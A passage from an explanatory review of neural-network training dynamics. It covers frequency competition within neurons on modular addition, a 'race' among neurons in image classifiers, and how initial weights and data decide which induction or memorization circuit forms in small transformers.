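They also used a frequency's initial signal and its rate of change at step 4 to predict whether it would survive. A simple classifier was right for 83.8% of frequencies. With p = 59, a value they used, there are 29 frequencies. If three to five survive, predicting that none will is right for 83–90% of them. Unless the classifier's test data contained a larger share of survivors, this accuracy adds little evidence beyond the correlation and the editing experiment.

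Although the frequencies compete, a network can need several of them to do the task well. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, it couldn't do the task. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was near zero. Networks with larger embeddings also kept more circles. The starting weights can therefore favour a frequency, but how many survive depends on the task and the design of the network.

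Which circuit wins also depends on the training method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on addition modulo 31 with a modified learning rule relied on more frequencies than those trained with the reference rule.

### A race inside each neuron

The embedding experiments show that a strong start helps, but not why. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains why for single neurons. Its main experiments use p = 23 and a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on all 529 pairs. The network has no embedding table, and each neuron has one input weight and one output weight for each of the 23 numbers.

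Any list of 23 numbers is a constant plus a sum of waves at the 11 possible frequencies. Leaving out the constants, a neuron's input and output weights for the number j are

input[j] = Σₖ rₖ cos(2πkj/p + φₖ)

output[j] = Σₖ sₖ cos(2πkj/p + ψₖ)

Here rₖ and sₖ are the sizes of the waves, and the phases φₖ and ψₖ are how far each wave is shifted. At initialization, every neuron is a mixture of all 11 frequencies. After training, each neuron has essentially one frequency left, and its output phase is twice its input phase.

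The doubling has a simple explanation if the neuron squares its input, as the paper's theory assumes. For the pair x and y, the neuron adds two waves, and the sum is proportional to cos(w(x+y)/2 + φ), where w = 2πk/p. Squaring this gives a wave in x + y with phase 2φ. To raise the score of the right answer, the output wave needs the same phase. The mismatch for each frequency is the phase gap:

D = 2φ − ψ

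While the weights are small, each frequency changes according to three equations:

dr/dt = 2p · r · s · cos D

ds/dt = p · r² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4s + r²/s) · sin D

(The paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.) In the first two equations, a frequency grows fastest when its phases match. If the gap between them is more than 90°, cos D is negative and the frequency shrinks at first. In the third equation, the gap closes over time, and closes faster when the waves are large, so growth and the closing of the gap speed each other up.

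Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start at the same size, with phase gaps of 20° and 80°. The table gives the size of each frequency's output wave over time, relative to its starting size, calculated from the equations. Time is measured in units of 1/(p × the starting size).

| Time | Gap of first frequency | Size of first frequency | Gap of second frequency | Size of second frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
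| 0 | 20° | 1.0 | 80° | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 6° | 1.3 | 32° | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 1° | 2.3 | 8° | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0° | 3.9 | 2° | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0° | 17 | 0° | 4.2 |

By time 0.5, both gaps have almost closed, yet the first frequency's lead in size keeps growing. That frequency is only about 0.09 units of time ahead, but growth accelerates with size, as in the product model, so the small head start produces a large difference in size. Soon after the last row, the weights are too large for the equations to hold.

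During this period, the two frequencies compete without affecting each other, because each equation contains only the sizes and phases of its own frequency.

The paper proves this for neurons that square their input, trained on the full table in infinitely small steps from small starting weights in which all frequencies have the same size. With high probability, the frequency whose gap is closest to zero, in either direction, comes to dominate the neuron. This takes time at most of order log p/(p × the starting size), ignoring smaller factors.

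Ordinary random weights give frequencies different initial sizes. In the paper's simulations, a larger initial wave and a smaller phase gap both helped a frequency win, so one with a large gap can presumably still win if it starts out large enough. The main experiments also used neurons that set negative inputs to zero, because training with squaring neurons is often unstable. The single-frequency pattern still appeared, but a neuron that started with one frequency also developed small components at multiples of it.

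*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result beyond addition. A group is a set of things, such as the rotations and reflections of a square, that combine according to certain rules. Every finite group has irreducible representations, which are the counterparts of frequencies. The paper proves that, under similar assumptions, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single representation (together with its mirror image, where the two differ). If the order of combination doesn't matter, as in addition, the representation that leads at the start wins and the others shrink exponentially relative to it.

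### What a neuron inherits and what training adds

In these models, a neuron inherits its eventual frequency from its random weights. The starting mixture doesn't do modular addition, though, and even a finished neuron can't do it alone. For each possible answer j, a squaring neuron with matched phases contributes an amount proportional to

cos²(w(x−y)/2) · [cos(w(x+y−j)) + 2cos(wj + 2φ) + cos(w(x+y+j) + 4φ)]

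Only the first term in the square brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase φ and cancel out across many neurons that share a frequency and have phases spread evenly around the circle.

When every frequency has the same number of neurons, the total is proportional to p/2 − 1 for the right answer, p/4 − 1 for 2x and 2y, and −1 for all other answers. For 5 + 9 with p = 23, the right answer, 14, gets 10.5, the false peaks at 10 and 18 get 4.75, and all the others get −1, so the network correctly picks 14.

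*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tests how much this balance matters by constructing networks of 128 neurons by hand. The loss was below 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11 frequencies and evenly spread phases. It averaged 1.64 with only one frequency. It was 4.8 with all 11 frequencies and phases from only a fifth of the circle, worse than the 3.1 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

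So training has to match the two layers' phases, make one frequency in each neuron much stronger than the others, and bring the neurons to similar sizes. The even spread comes partly from the random start, since random phases cover the whole circle and the strongest frequency varies from neuron to neuron. Almost any large set of random neurons will work. The starting weights determine which neuron gets which frequency, but not what the network as a whole computes.

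This also explains an apparent conflict with Ding's results. Most frequencies died out in Ding's network, but all 11 survive in the network of 512 neurons. In the 512-neuron network, the frequencies compete separately within each neuron, and every frequency prevails in some neurons. In Ding's network, all the neurons take their input from the same embedding table, and strong weight decay probably penalizes keeping frequencies the network doesn't need.

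When the network was trained on only 75% of the table with strong weight decay, the same competition between frequencies began while it was memorizing. By step 2,200, when memorization was complete, a leading frequency had started to emerge in the neurons, along with noise that weight decay later removed. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so it doesn't show how reliably the starting weights predict which frequency wins.

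### Predicting which neurons grow large

Addition tables are unusual because mathematicians can list the possible features in advance. In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) studies which neurons end up with large weights in networks with one hidden layer that sort photographs into two classes. This question matters for the lottery ticket conjecture because pruning usually keeps the large weights.

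Pinson describes three processes:

- Alignment: Each neuron's incoming weights turn towards a target direction. Early on, this is roughly the sum of the images in one class minus the sum of those in the other, counting only images that activate the neuron.
- Unlocking: The neuron's weights grow very little while they point far from the target, and quickly once they are close to it.
- Racing: Neurons that arrive early grow large and reduce the error. The smaller error weakens the gradient for all the neurons with the same target, so late arrivals never catch up.

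Let m be the length of a neuron's incoming weights multiplied by the length of its outgoing weights, and δ its angle from the target. Just before the loss drops,

dm/dt ≈ c · m · cos δ

where c depends on the learning rate, the images and the remaining error. If two neurons start at the same size, with fixed angles of 30° and 60°, their ratio grows as e^(0.37ct). By the time ct reaches 10, the first is about 39 times as large as the second. Unlike the frequencies inside one neuron, these neurons do affect one another, through the error they share.

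In the main experiment, 250 neurons learned to separate 200 greyscale photographs of aeroplanes and cats from cars and birds. Pinson compared each neuron's angle early in training with its final size. The angle at step 0 already largely predicted the final size, and the angle at step 500, still before the loss dropped, predicted it very well. Pinson shows this in plots but gives no correlation, so we can't say exactly how much better the later prediction was.

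The difference between the two predictions measures Nanda's difficulty in training steps. The starting weights determine much of the outcome, but some of it is settled during the first few hundred steps. As a neuron's weight vector turns, different images activate the neuron, which changes its target. Frankle's pruned versions of large image networks similarly needed weights from shortly after the start of training.

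Pinson gives two more reasons why no early measurement can identify all the winners. Groups of neurons with different targets learn at different speeds, so pruning at a fixed early step may delete a slow group that the network will need later. The targets can also move once the loss falls, so neurons that were badly placed may still win.

The race was most pronounced with very small starting weights. At a more conventional scale, the long plateau in the loss disappeared and the exponential pattern was less clear. With 2,000 photographs the pattern was even less clear, perhaps because a more complicated task has more targets and fewer neurons competing for each. The angle remained predictive in both cases. The experiments didn't retrain the large neurons in isolation, so they explain which neurons pruning would keep but don't show whether those neurons would make a winning ticket.

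The training data determine the targets, and the starting weights determine which neurons reach them first. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the same algorithm appeared in different heads in different language models. But an induction circuit needs several heads or layers to work together, so the starting angle of one component may not be enough to predict which circuit forms.

### Three possible induction circuits

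Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied whether the starting weights decide which circuit forms in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They used a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so three circuits are possible. The training sequences consisted of pairs of tokens, and each sequence used new random vectors for its tokens, so memorization couldn't help.

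The researchers varied two starting values, β and β″. β is how strongly the layer-2 head matches its query to what layer 1 wrote, and β″ is how strongly the layer-3 head matches its query to what layer 2 wrote. They picked both at random between 0 and 0.6, started everything else at zero, and trained the network. They then kept one circuit at a time and counted the one that gave the lowest loss as the winner. They repeated this several thousand times.

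| Layers in the circuit | Matching strength it uses | Starting values that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | β | Large β and large β″ |
| 1 and 3 | Neither β nor β″ | Larger β |
| 2 and 3 | β″ | Large β″ |

Whether a circuit wins can depend on the starting strength of parts it doesn't use. A large β favours the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which doesn't use β. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 does use β, but it needs a large β″ as well to win. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 wins if its own parts start out strong.

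Musat and colleagues tentatively suggest an explanation. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 both need the layer-1 head to attend to the previous token, so they can help each other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both, because it uses the layer-2 head for that step and the layer-3 head for a different kind of matching. A large β″ strengthens this third circuit, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and so may make it easier for the one in layers 1 and 2 to form. The curves from 12 training runs appear to support this explanation.

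When plotted by their two starting values, the runs fall into regions with different winners, and the boundaries between these regions fit the explanation. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 has a very sharp boundary with each of the others, so a tiny change in a starting value can change the winner. The boundary between the two cooperating circuits is blurred.

This is clear evidence that starting weights can decide between circuits that solve the same task. It also shows that a researcher looking for the initial advantage would miss part of the cause by measuring only the winning circuit's own starting weights. This strengthens the objection, raised earlier against Fittschen's conclusion, that a head's advantage may depend on weights elsewhere in the network, such as the embeddings.

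The experiment differs greatly from a real random initialization, however. Musat and colleagues varied only two numbers, and after every step they removed any change outside seven chosen directions in weight space. They also fixed the matrices that determine what each head copies. A language model has many more heads and many more ways for circuits to help or hinder one another. The circuits that win early in a language model may not last either, as Xu found.

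### When memorized answers come first

Induction circuits also compete with memorized associations, and the data have more influence on that competition. Musat and colleagues analysed a two-layer transformer that could predict the second token of a pair either by looking for an earlier copy of the pair in the text or by relying on a memorized association, such as "Turing" after "Alan". Memorization needs only one change to the output layer, whereas induction needs three parts to develop together. In their experiment, memorization came first.

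Once the model has memorized an association, it already gets some predictions right, and those examples no longer push it towards induction. Let f_r be the share of examples that ask about rare tokens, which the model can't memorize. Let f_v be the share of the remaining examples in which the text pairs a common token with something unusual, such as "Alan" with "Baker". Musat and colleagues proved that memorization multiplies the average gradient for the induction circuit by about

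f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v

If 10% of examples involve rare tokens and 20% of the others have an unusual answer, the induction circuit gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, or 28%, of the training signal it would have had without memorization, so it develops more slowly. The proof assumes that the memorized associations are already strong, the vocabulary is large, and the usual answer doesn't appear elsewhere in the text by chance.

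Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs b times in a long text, the gradient for induction is about b times as large, so two occurrences would raise the 28% to about 56%. None of this depends on the model's random starting weights, and a developer could change the balance by choosing different text.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also reports a race between memorization and induction. Models memorized when a property of the training data was below a threshold and developed an induction head when it was above, with few cases in between. Slowing the learning of only the induction circuit moved the threshold. Near the threshold, seeds fell into two groups according to when induction appeared. The seed may therefore matter most when the data favor two circuits almost equally.

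### Is the induction head a winning ticket?

Musat and colleagues describe the induction head as a winning ticket and tested this in the same two-layer transformer. They identified four directions in weight space, three for the parts of the induction circuit and one for memorized associations. They then trained the network again and, after every step, removed everything in the trainable weights outside those four directions. The two abilities developed much as they had in the unrestricted network.

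Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets differ from Musat's four directions because the weights that a mask keeps can change independently, whereas a direction is a fixed pattern across many weights, which have to change together. In a network with two weights, a mask might keep the first and delete the second, while a direction might keep both and force them to stay equal. Musat's directions allow only four numbers to change, but each can control a whole matrix.

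Frankle and Carbin's masks were tied to one random network, whereas Musat and colleagues derived their four directions from the symmetries of the task and the design of the transformer, so the same four should work for any seed. Restricting training to those four directions also discards nearly all of the random starting weights. The test therefore supports the earlier finding that an induction circuit can grow along a few directions without the others, but it gives no evidence that the random network contained a lucky subnetwork.
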